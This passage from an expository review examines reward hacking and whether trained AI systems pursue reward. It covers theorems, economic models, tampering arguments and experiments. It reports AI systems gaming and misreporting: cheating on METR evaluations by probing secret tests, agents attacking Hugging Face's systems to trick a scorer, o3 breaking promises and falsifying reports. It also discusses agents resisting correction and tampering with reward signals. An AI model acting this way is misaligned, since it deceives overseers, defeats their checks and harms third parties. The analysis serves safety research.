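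Reward models can make this error because people judge a situation partly by where it is leading. A person who chooses vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy. Marklund and colleagues prove that when people compare single transitions in this way, the standard method of fitting a reward to their choices recovers the value function plus a constant instead of the reward. With longer clips, it recovers a mixture of the reward and the value function. Severe failure also requires an environment in which the agent can rarely reach the goal but can stay at the means indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues leave open how common such environments are.

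### How much information a safe reward needs

The faults in all these examples are easy to fix once someone notices them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), by the same three researchers, examines whether a designer could rule out every serious fault in advance. It covers rewards that depend only on outcomes, which it calls consequentialist, and excludes those that score actions directly, as when a system learns to imitate people.

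The paper defines catastrophe by comparing two kinds of agent, neither of which has any information about the designer's goals. The first also has no information about its environment when it chooses its policy. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little harm. The best expected true reward that such an agent can achieve is the contemporary value, V₀. The second kind is highly capable, knows its environment perfectly and maximises a reward function unrelated to the designer's goals. It might rearrange the world to produce an arbitrary pattern of pixels on its camera. The best expected true reward in this case is the primordial value, V̄, which the paper takes to be much lower than V₀.

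A catastrophe is an expected true reward below a threshold V†, which lies between V₀ and a baseline b. The baseline is V̄ plus half the standard deviation of the true reward that the capable but misdirected agent obtains. A catastrophe in this sense need not mean extinction, or even a large loss if V† is close to V₀.

The main theorem gives a lower bound on the information that a safe proxy must carry about the true reward. It measures information in bits, where one bit is enough to answer one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If the agent's performance is at least V†, then

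information ≥ (1/p) × [ V† log₂(V†/b) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − b)) ].

Here p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, that is, the average probability that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried. The expression in square brackets is a KL divergence. The theorem makes four main assumptions:

- The agent knows the environment and finds a policy that maximises the proxy exactly.
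- The designer fixes the proxy without knowing which outcomes the environment will allow.
- What the designer values is unrelated to what is attainable.
- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, so knowing that one outcome is good says nothing about any other.

Take a threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million. The bracket is

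0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) = 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits,

and the bound is 2.33 million bits.

A simplified case shows where the multiplication comes from. The outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups, and the environment makes just one group attainable. The agent picks the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. With an uninformed proxy, this outcome would be good 1% of the time, and raising that to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits of information. But the designer doesn't know which group will be attainable, so the proxy has to work for an average group, which takes at least 2.33 million bits across all the groups.

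This total is about 290 kilobytes, the size of a short novel. If the information came only from people comparing pairs, and each comparison gave at most one bit, the designer would need at least 2.33 million comparisons. That is a lot of work, but a company could pay for it, so the total by itself isn't prohibitive.

Marklund and colleagues expect real cases to be far worse. For a coding agent, an outcome is a whole future history of requests, data and test logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the proxy would have to cover millions or billions of them. But their analysis ties the bracket to the information needed to pick out some safe outcome, which depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If one history in a thousand is safe, picking one out takes about 10 bits, however long the histories are. It takes terabytes only if safe histories are almost unimaginably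 rare. They may be that rare among all possible strings of data, most of which are noise. A short rule could exclude the noise, but the analysis assumes independent rewards, which makes such rules useless.

### Whether good outcomes resemble one another

People's preferences follow patterns. Someone who dislikes one future in which the power grid fails will dislike most others in which it fails. Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and prove a second theorem that allows for one kind of pattern. They divide the outcomes into known cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same true reward, and the rewards of different cells are independent. The bound keeps its form, but p is now the average probability that a capable agent could reach some outcome in the most attainable cell.

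The result depends heavily on how attainability varies within a cell. Suppose the environment is deterministic, each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and each cell contains ten million outcomes.

| Attainability within a cell | Chance that the cell is attainable | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes together or none | 0.000001 | 2.33 million bits |
| Each outcome independently | 0.99995 | 2.33 bits |

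Marklund and colleagues argue for the first row because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. This is plausible when a cell contains nearly identical histories, but less so for a broad cell such as "the grid stays up all year". The weather and the demand for power rule out almost every particular history in that cell, but a competent operator can nearly always reach one of the remaining ones. The size of the bound therefore depends on how broad a category of outcomes can be while people still value them all about equally. That depends on human values and can't be derived from the theorem.

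The proof does not assume that the agent is malicious or malfunctioning. In the paper's example, a utility company rewards a coding agent for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The company could forbid both actions once it had thought of them. Marklund and colleagues concede that designers can usually patch any one failure, but say the difficulty is the number of possible failures. They also note that the theorem does not cover a designer who can keep updating the reward, as proposed by Russell and by Silver and Sutton. It also does not cover an agent with limited ability to optimise, which Marklund and colleagues prove can do better than V₀ even with a poor proxy.

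### Reward hacking as an incentive problem

Economists studied a similar problem long before AI researchers did. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the designer of a reward to someone drafting a contract, who also has to turn an intention into workable terms. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that workers with several tasks shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang (2026) apply their model to AI in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*.

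In their version, the quality of an agent's work has N dimensions, such as accuracy, clarity and brevity, and the evaluation covers only K of them. The agent divides a limited budget of effort among all N. Its behaviour reflects the evaluation with weight λ and the designer's true goal with weight 1 − λ. If w is the true importance of a dimension and r its weight in the evaluation, the agent acts as if its importance were

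λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers it, and (1 − λ)w if it does not.

Uncovered dimensions therefore get too little effort, or at most the right amount. Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is unavoidable whatever the training method. This follows quite directly from the assumption that λ is above zero, so it is more informative to ask how large the loss is.

Suppose two dimensions of quality matter equally, the evaluation covers only one, and quality on each is the square root of the effort spent on it. With 100 units of effort, an even split is best. With λ = 0.5 and r = w = 1, the agent spends 80 units on the covered dimension and 20 on the other, and total quality falls from 14.1 to 13.4, a loss of 5%. An agent that responded only to the evaluation would spend all 100 units on the covered dimension and lose 29%. These losses are modest because quality can't fall below zero here,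 whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell allowed an omitted attribute to get worse without limit.

The model also predicts where distortion will appear. The distortion index for a dimension is the agent's effective weight on that dimension divided by its true importance. If people who rate answers reward length at three times its real worth and λ is 0.5, the index is 2 for length and 0.5 for anything the evaluation misses. Designers can often calculate a reward model's weights before deployment, which employers can't do for most measures of human work. But designers still need estimates of the true weights, and they used a proxy because those weights are hard to state.

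Wang and Huang also argue that tools make the problem worse. Every pair of tools that interact adds a dimension of quality, such as whether the agent passes the right file from one to the other, so the number of dimensions grows with the square of the number of tools. Spending on evaluation usually grows more slowly, so the share of dimensions covered falls towards zero. They infer that distortion rises, but in their model this depends on λ. The table assumes that a fifth of all pairs interact, that the evaluation covers one dimension per tool, and that all else is as above.

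| Tools | Dimensions | Share covered | Loss with λ = 0.5 | Loss with λ close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 53% | 5% | 27% |
| 100 | 1,090 | 9% | 3% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 100,900 | 1% | 0.5% | 90% |

When λ is 0.5 the loss shrinks, because the agent can shift only a small share of its effort to the few covered dimensions and divides the rest correctly. Adding tools is dangerous mainly when the agent puts little weight on anything except its evaluation. Counting dimensions may also overstate the resources evaluation needs, since one test of whether a finished program works can check many interactions at once.

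### When the agent can alter the signal

Wang and Huang conjecture that beyond some level of capability, agents would go beyond exploiting gaps in the evaluation and begin to damage the evaluation itself. Reward tampering means corrupting the process that produces the reward, for instance by interfering with a sensor or the memory that stores the reward. Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking, in which the corrupted signal is the proxy. They note that a reward function could in principle penalise all tampering if the state recorded its effects.

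In the pump example, a working pump is worth 77.1 under the best policy. Suppose the operator can spend one step rewiring the meter so that it reads 100 at every later step. During the rewiring, the pump earns nothing and doesn't wear. An operator that maximises the meter's readings values this option at 0.9 × 100/(1 − 0.9) = 900, which is more than 77.1, so it rewires the meter.

Tom Everitt and colleagues published an analysis of a proposed fix in 2021. The agent predicts the effects of its plan, then judges them by its current reward function rather than by the signals it will receive later. Rewiring the meter wastes a step and adds nothing to the pump's real earnings, so its value is at most 0.9 × 77.1 = 69.4, and the operator does not do it.

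The fix can make correction harder. Suppose the designers learn that repairs release a poisonous gas, and want to install a new reward under which the operator will never repair. Judged by its current reward, the operator would lose as much from this change as from the software update that replaced its repair rule, so it would sacrifice up to 14.1 in reward to prevent the correction. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that plans as if it would follow its current reward for ever, whatever happens to its reward function. This agent sees no loss in the correction, so it has no reason to resist it. But it also has no reason to protect its reward function from damage, and would accept that software update for a bonus of 5.

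The current reward function also does not protect against false inputs. If it counts the watered tomato plants in a camera image, the agent can raise its reward by putting a picture of watered plants in front of the camera. To prevent this, the reward has to depend on the agent's best estimate of the real state, so the designer has to define a watered plant in terms of the agent's model of the world.

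Often an agent is not given its reward function and must infer what produces the rewards it receives. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced agent in this position would probably tamper with its reward signal. Its experience fits equally well with reward depending on the state of the world and with reward being whatever number reaches its input. The agent can test which is true by interfering with the signal. By running this test, the pump's operator would lose 7.7 if reward depends on real earnings and gain about 823 if it depends on the meter. The test is therefore worthwhile once the operator gives the meter hypothesis a probability of about 1%.

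Cohen, Hutter and Osborne assume, among other things, that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty, that it loses little by testing hypotheses about what determines its reward, and that it has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended. They expect an agent that gained control of its reward to keep using resources to secure that control, to people's detriment. Their argument is strong for an agent that meets these conditions, since a planner like AIXI would weigh up both the intended hypothesis and the alternative, but it doesn't establish that training produces such agents.

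### Over-optimised reward models

An experimenter who knows both the proxy return and the true return can measure the gap between them. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Alexander Pan and colleagues, who built flawed rewards by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. In some experiments the two returns rose together for a while, and then the true return collapsed as the proxy return kept rising.

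Also in 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied the reward models used to train language models. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead and trained smaller proxy reward models on its scores. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked both scores as the policy moved away from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. Larger proxy models, and more data to train them on, reduced the fall in the gold score. Because the gold model was also a neural network, the results show how far one model's scores can drift from another's, which may differ from how far they drift from human judgement.

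The formula for KL-regularised control reproduces this pattern. Suppose a model can give a plain answer (worth 0 under both the proxy and the true reward), a good answer (worth 1 under both) or a flawed answer (worth 2 under the proxy and −1 under the true reward). It initially gives these answers with probabilities of 0.700, 0.299 and 0.001, respectively.

| Policy | Probability of the flawed answer | Proxy score | True score |
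|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| β = 1 | 0.5% | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| β = 0.5 | 1.8% | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| β = 0.25 | 15% | 1.11 | 0.67 |
| β = 0.1 | 99% | 1.99 | −0.97 |

At first, training mostly replaces plain answers with good ones, which raises both rewards. Flawed answers are still too rare to affect the average much. Once few plain answers remain, almost all further gains in the proxy reward come from replacing good answers with flawed ones.

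### Gridworlds for language models

AI Safety Gridworlds, which Jan Leike and colleagues published in 2017, are small grid-based games for testing agents. Some of them have an observed reward, which the agent is trained on, and a hidden reward that measures what the designer wants. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted nine of these games into text so that language models could play them. A model sees the grid as characters and chooses one move at a time, for up to 50 steps.

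Four large models were first tested without any training on the games. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a penalised tile, but the observed reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 28.1 and a hidden reward of 13.4. This is weak evidence of reward hacking, because the prompts described neither the reward nor the goal, and a model that simply heads for the exit would produce the same gap. In another game, one model earned a high hidden reward for not avoiding an off switch, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the switch for an object to collect.

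Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the observed reward. In Boat Race, a model is supposed to complete laps, but it earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The trained models stepped back and forth over one arrow instead of completing laps.

| Game and model size | Observed, before | Hidden, before | Observed, after | Hidden, after |
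|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 7 billion | −50 | −56 | about 25 | about 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14 billion | −63 | −63 | about 40 | about 25 |
| Boat Race, 7 billion | −24 | −23 | about 22 | about 0 |
| Boat Race, 14 billion | −35 | −29 | about 22 | about 0 |

(In Absent Supervisor, the 7-billion figures after training come from two of three runs, since the third made little progress. The 14-billion runs in both games ended before training had fully converged.)

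Training widened the gap between the two rewards in every row. But the hidden reward also rose in every row, by 88 points for the larger model in Absent Supervisor. This doesn't fit the paper's summary that training fails to improve hidden performance. The untrained models were so bad at the games that learning to play at all raised both rewards. If the untrained model is the reference policy, these results don't meet Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, although the trained models settled on behaviour the designer didn't want.

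Çağatan and Zhao blame a failure to explore, in which a competent model finds a rewarding routine at once and never tries the safe alternative. They tested several remedies:

- Giving credit to individual steps instead of whole games made no difference.
- Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the short cut but didn't prevent it.
- Showing the model its last ten moves instead of two didn't help.
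- A small bonus for randomness had no effect, and a larger one made the output incoherent.

Poor exploration can't be the whole explanation. When the supervisor is absent, the shortcut earns more observed reward, so a model that had tried every path would still take it. In Boat Race, the two routines earn almost the same observed reward. The trained models earned about 22 by going back and forth, while an untrained Qwen3 model that completed laps earned 24, with a hidden reward of 48. Better exploration could have added at most a couple of points to the observed reward, which training was maximising.

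## Whether trained AI systems pursue their reward

In their argument about tampering, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne start with an agent that already tries to obtain reward. But developers train a neural network by adjusting its parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent, and the trained network may receive a lot of reward without having reward as its goal.

### What reward does to a network

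Alexander Turner, who led the work on power-seeking, argued in 2022 that trained agents usually do not try to obtain reward. He wrote that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". He thought the word "reward" was misleading because it suggests something the agent would want, and proposed "cognition-updater" instead.

In the policy gradient, the return only sets the size and direction of each change to the parameters, and the network doesn't receive it as an input. Suppose a pump operator's policy has a single parameter, the log-odds of repairing a worn pump. Training raises this number until the operator almost always repairs. The finished policy is one number, which can't contain a representation of reward. If each repair began to cost 1,000, the operator would keep repairing until further training lowered the number.

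A large network could contain an idea of reward, but whether it pursues reward depends on whether training connects that idea to its actions. Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, and those were about rubbish. Later the robot learns what the button does. It has never acted in order to get the button pressed, so training has never strengthened that motive, and Turner sees no reason why the robot would seize the button. But he says the robot could come to want reward if it had already been thinking about the button while it picked up rubbish, because training would have strengthened those thoughts as well.

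Turner's argument is compatible with the proof that Q-learning finds the policy with the highest return, because the proof requires the agent to try every action in every state. He points out that a robot that did this in the real world would soon destroy itself. He also accepts that reward can become an agent's goal. People probably learn in part from reward signals in the brain, and some, such as drug addicts, pursue the signals themselves. In 2023 he added a note limiting the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO.

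Parts of Turner's argument had appeared in 2019, when Eric Drexler distinguished reinforcement learning systems from the agents they produce, and Evan Hubinger and colleagues separated the objective used in training from the objective of the trained system. Several researchers told Turner that they already accepted the distinction, but they disagreed with him about what strong training would produce.

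### Selection for aiming at the score

A system that understands the world well and picks the actions it expects to lead to reward will get as much reward as a system that tries to complete the task, and more whenever the scorer makes a mistake. Training favours whatever gets more reward, so Turner's critics expect it to favour aiming at reward unless the reward matches the task perfectly, which it rarely does.

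The formula for KL-regularised control shows what this argument depends on. Suppose that on some coding problem a model starts its reasoning with the user's needs 999 times in 1,000, which leads to a score of 0.95, and with what the grader will check once in 1,000, which leads to a score of 1. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of starting with the grader by exp(0.05/β). The probability of doing so rises from 0.1% to 0.2% with β = 0.1, to 13% with β = 0.01, and to 96% with β = 0.005. Strong enough optimisation can therefore turn a small difference in score into an almost complete change of reasoning. But if the model never starts with the grader before optimisation, the probability stays at zero whatever β is.

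Turner's argument depends on the starting probability, while his critics' argument depends on the multiplier. The rubbish robot's starting probability might well be zero, but a language model's probably isn't, because it was trained on a great deal of text about graders, rewards and cheating.

Exploration also complicates the critics' case. Early in training, reward and task completion may coincide so closely that the agent comes to care about the task. If it later understands its situation, it may avoid experiences that would change what it cares about.

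Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has widened the hypothesis to a family of motives that would all do well in training, including reward-seeking. Its *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that training might favour these motives because they apply in so many situations. A system that sought reward only as a means to some hidden long-term goal would need extra reasoning to check whether seeking reward still served that goal. If that check never changed the system's behaviour in training, it might disappear. Redwood considers it far from certain that any of these motives will arise.

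### Systems that search for reward

Turner's argument is weaker for programs that plan. AlphaZero examines possible continuations of a game and picks the move most likely to win. Suppose one move leads to a win by a single point in 99% of continuations, and another leads to a win by twenty points in 95%. A program whose reward depends only on winning picks the first move. Go programs behave this way, giving up territory when they are ahead and taking large risks when they are behind. One of Turner's critics took this as clear evidence that such a system optimises its reward, and not merely things that were previously correlated with it, such as capturing pieces.

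Turner replied that the search relies on a value network, which learned its estimates from past games. The network may favour positions that merely resemble earlier wins. His critic answered that deeper search corrects such errors, since a search that reached the end of every possible game would depend only on the rules. That is true in principle, but no computer can search Go so deeply, so AlphaZero maximises an estimate of its reward, and the estimate improves with search.

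AlphaZero also represents reward very narrowly. Its model contains the board and the rules but not the computer that records the result, so it can't plan to alter the record, whereas a planner with a model of the whole world could. Language models trained by policy gradients have no built-in search like AlphaZero's, but they can write out several options and compare them before acting, and what they write may be about the grader.

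### Attributing a goal to a system

An outside observer may want to infer a system's goal from its behaviour. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman inverted the usual control problem by asking which quadratic costs, if any, would make a given linear controller optimal.

The scalar example shows what an observer can learn about a controller's cost from its behaviour. The next state is x + u, and the cost per step is now qx² + u², where q is the weight on deviations from zero. An observer sees the controller remove 61.8% of the deviation at each step. If the observer knows that future costs aren't discounted, they can conclude that q is 1. But the same behaviour is optimal for q = 2.618 when γ = 0.5, so an observer who doesn't know γ can't determine q. The claim that a controller is optimal for some cost of this form can also be false. For example, a controller that removes 150% of the deviation overshoots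 zero at every step, and no positive q makes it optimal, even though it brings the state closer to zero.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied the same question for MDPs in 2000, under the name inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose an observer knows how the pump works and sees an operator who always repairs it when it wears. Let g be the reward for running a working pump, b the reward for running a worn one, and c the reward for a repair. With γ = 0.9, always repairing is optimal if and only if

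b ≤ 0.76g + 0.24c.

Very different goals satisfy this condition:

| What the operator might want | g | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| To earn money, as in the original problem | 10 | 4 | −5 |
| To avoid running a worn pump | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| To carry out repairs for their own sake | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is a constant reward, which fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell had to add criteria to choose among the candidates, such as preferring rewards under which the operator's choices earn clearly more than the alternatives.

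Changing the environment can distinguish some of the candidate rewards. If the operator is offered a pump that never wears out, one who wants money will accept it and one who enjoys repairs will refuse. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) note in *General agents contain world models* that the reward can be fully determined only from optimal behaviour in several environments. The same difficulty affects any claim about what a trained network pursues. As long as the grader rewards exactly what the developer wants, a system that pursues the grader's approval behaves just like one that pursues the task.

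### What competence reveals about knowledge

Behaviour is a better guide to what an agent knows. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that takes instructions. Each instruction is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching a certain state and then taking a certain action, or a choice between several sequences. Let n be the largest number of subgoals in a sequence, and let δ be the agent's failure rate, so that its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always sees the current state and never acts at random.

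Under these assumptions, anyone who can question the agent can work out each transition probability p with an error of at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / [(n − 1)(1 − δ)] ).

The proof uses instructions that work like bets. The pump's operator is told to press one of two buttons. If it presses the left one, it succeeds only if at most k of the next ten runs of a working pump wear it out. If it presses the right one, it succeeds only if more than k do. The operator repairs the pump whenever it wears out but can't influence how often that happens, so it can only bet on the likelier outcome. If the chance of wear is 0.2 per run, the probability that at most one run in ten causes wear is 38%, and the probability that at most two do is 68%. A competent operator therefore presses right when k is 1 and left when k is 2. The switch at 2 gives an estimate of 2/10 for the chance of wear. If the chance had been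 0.4, the switch would have come at 4.

With p = 0.2, a failure rate of 10% and n = 101, the error is at most 0.06. With a failure rate of 90%, the same bound requires n = 901. Even an agent that does badly must therefore encode an accurate model if it maintains that success rate on long enough instructions. Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes are an exception, because Richens and colleagues prove that even optimal behaviour by such agents need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities.

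They also tested the method on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some instructions, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models still had a low average error. The error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random, provided the failure rate is below 1/2. The rate must be below 1/2 because an agent that tossed a coin between the two buttons would have at least half the best possible chance of success, but its choices would reveal nothing. With a hundred runs instead of ten, p = 0.2 and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 0.07. Cifuentes also shows that instructions with just two alternatives are enough for agents that don't act at random, so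 the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals.

The extension to partial observation covers even an agent that sees nothing, because the instructions refer to the real states and set no deadline. An agent that moves at random will eventually visit every state, and under these instructions no observation would improve its chances. The agent uses all its knowledge in its opening bet, and it may achieve the goal without realising it. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the instructions refer to observations instead, and might fail if the agent had to reach the goal quickly.

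### Why a world model is not yet a goal

In both theorems, the goal comes from outside the agent. An operator that can follow any instruction needs to know that the chance of wear is 0.2, whether it is told to keep the pump running or to wear it out. The recovered model is the same either way, so we can't tell from it which goal the operator would choose without an instruction. Richens and colleagues add that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it.

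An agent would need a model of its grader to pursue the grader's approval, but having the model wouldn't make it pursue that approval. The theorems also don't guarantee that a capable agent knows how to tamper with its reward. Successful tampering may be very rare in the agent's experience, and for rare transitions the error can be large compared with the true probability.

### Habits, scores and rewards

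Suppose a coding agent was rewarded in training whenever its programs passed certain tests, and it now sometimes cheats. It might be repeating a trick that used to work, trying to pass whatever check it faces, or trying to obtain reward. Two changes would distinguish these explanations.

| What drives the agent | The scorer starts to check something else | The agent can record the maximum reward, but only by failing the check |
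|---|---|---|
| Habit | Repeats the old trick | Repeats the old trick |
| The task as scored | Tries to pass the new check | Passes the check |
| Reward | Tries to pass the new check if that earns reward | Fails the check and takes the reward |

Turner's definition of a reward optimiser matches the last row. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

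The best-known early experiment suggests that trained agents act out of habit rather than pursue reward. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. Running right and collecting the coin had earned the same reward in training, so training did not favour either. An agent that pursued reward would have gone for the coin. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment as a case of right outputs for the wrong reasons. But a small game-playing network has no representation of being in training, so the result is weak evidence about language models that do.

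Language models readily find flaws in how they are scored. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with deliberate loopholes, which models often learned to exploit without being told to. This would happen under any of the explanations in the table, because training strengthens whatever earns reward.

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of models that learned to cheat in coding environments from Anthropic's production training. Højmark and colleagues cite it as evidence that training on open reward hacking increases misbehaviour on unrelated prompts. A narrow habit, such as skipping difficult tests, wouldn't spread this way. But the misbehaviour doesn't establish that the models pursue reward, since a model may have learned to act like the kind of system that cheats.

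A remedy called inoculation prompting makes that reading more plausible. Developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable, so the behaviour they reward is closer to the behaviour they ask for. The misbehaviour then spreads less, although Højmark and colleagues note that it doesn't always disappear. If the reward alone determined what a model came to pursue, changing the instructions would make no difference. On this point the evidence favours Turner's view that the effect of a reward depends on what the network was computing when it received the reward.

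A network can learn to aim at a scoring process if someone deliberately trains it to. Anthropic trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, and concluded from its behaviour in new situations that the model had internalised that objective. It is harder to establish whether ordinary training has the same effect.

### Cheating on evaluations

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, encountered the problem in June 2026 when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. METR (2026) counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited bugs in the evaluation or used methods the task had ruled out. On METR's standard test set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how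 METR treated those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out about a task's secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. A fixed habit is an unlikely explanation for such methods, because they depend on working out how a particular task is scored. Nor could the model have been earning reward in the technical sense, since METR was testing it and not training it. The task as scored fits best. The model might also have misjudged what was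 allowed, and METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat. (OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication. METR states that the review didn't change its conclusions.)

In a more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity evaluation attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation in which METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' written reasoning. The reason agents most often gave for joining the attack was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

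Habit doesn't easily explain such a long effort to understand a scorer. But the agents didn't behave like simple maximisers of their own return, because some gave up their own attempts so that they could gather information for the others. Their reasoning suggests that they were preoccupied with passing the evaluation. It doesn't establish whether they wanted to pass for its own sake, and the reasons an agent writes down may not be the ones that produced its actions.

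### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, designed an experiment that doesn't rely on stated reasons. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs. To measure reward-seeking, they change these beliefs and observe whether the behaviour changes.

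Telling a model what a grader prefers doesn't work, because capable models suspect they are being tested. One model reasoned that it should follow users' preferences because graders would reward that. The researchers instead generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, that describe a grader's preferences as established fact. They then trained the model to predict this text, much as it had learned from ordinary text.

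Early trials also showed that a model that learned the grader liked a certain coding style might infer that users liked it too, and adopt it for their sake. The researchers therefore trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader wants A and the company's leadership wants B, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the first copy does A more often than the second, the grader has more influence than the leadership.

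They applied the method to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but later needs the tool to finish its task. The table shows the share of about 300 attempts in which it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
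|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The odds of a broken promise were higher when the grader rewarded finishing the task, about twice as high for the early version and about 68 times as high for the late version. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, produced the same pattern.

A habit of finishing tasks no matter what wouldn't change in response to documents about a grader, so habit can't explain the late version's behaviour. Loyalty to the task can't explain it either, since this version usually kept its promise and gave up the task when it believed the grader preferred honesty. The behaviour comes close to Turner's definition of a reward optimiser, but this wasn't a full test, because nobody offered the model a way to take the reward while failing the grader's check.

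The researchers repeated the experiment with harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, on 14 coding evaluations and four versions of o3. On average, the grader's influence grew during training compared with that of users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Comparisons that left out the grader changed much less, so the later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to documents about authorities. The growth was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

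To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, one each to please the grader, the users and the leadership. The method usually identified the right authority, but on three of four evaluations it found the version trained to please users slightly more responsive to the grader than to users. They attribute this to weak training of that version, and the unmodified model already leaned towards the grader. This error still leaves some doubt about the method's estimates of the absolute size of the grader's influence, as opposed to its growth.

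They also tested models that other researchers had trained to cheat. The average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style rose from 33 percentage points before this training to 86 after it for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Learning to cheat apparently makes models more responsive to graders in general, though how much varies widely between models.

Written reasoning shows only part of this attention. On tests designed to provoke it, the early and late versions of o3 discussed graders in 30–32% of transcripts, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Højmark and colleagues also describe findings about the internals of Anthropic's models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model didn't write about it. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing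 the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered the reward it earned in training.

In Turner's argument, the rubbish robot had no reason to seize the button because it had never thought about the button while earning reward. Some language models evidently do think about their graders while earning reward, and those thoughts help them earn more. If reward works as Turner describes, training should strengthen those thoughts.

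Such a model's final goal is still unclear. It might be the grader's approval itself, or approval might be a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to the model's parameters. Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately covers both. Researchers who first read the late o3's reasoning often concluded that it was only seeking reward within each task and was therefore less worrying. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* disputes this and gives the correct interpretation as "we can't tell what it is".

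## Whether constraints and caution make reward maximisation safe

A designer who can't tell what a trained system is pursuing can still try to limit what it does. Control engineers worked on such limits long before language models, because their mathematical models of the systems they controlled were never exact and a bad controller could wreck a plant. Some of their tools change the problem the agent solves, and others restrict how far the agent may go in solving it. Each has a mathematical guarantee that depends on something the designer must specify correctly.

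### A limit on expected cost

A constrained MDP keeps the reward and adds a second number for each step, a cost c, with a limit d on its expected total:

maximise E[Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t)] subject to E[Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ d.

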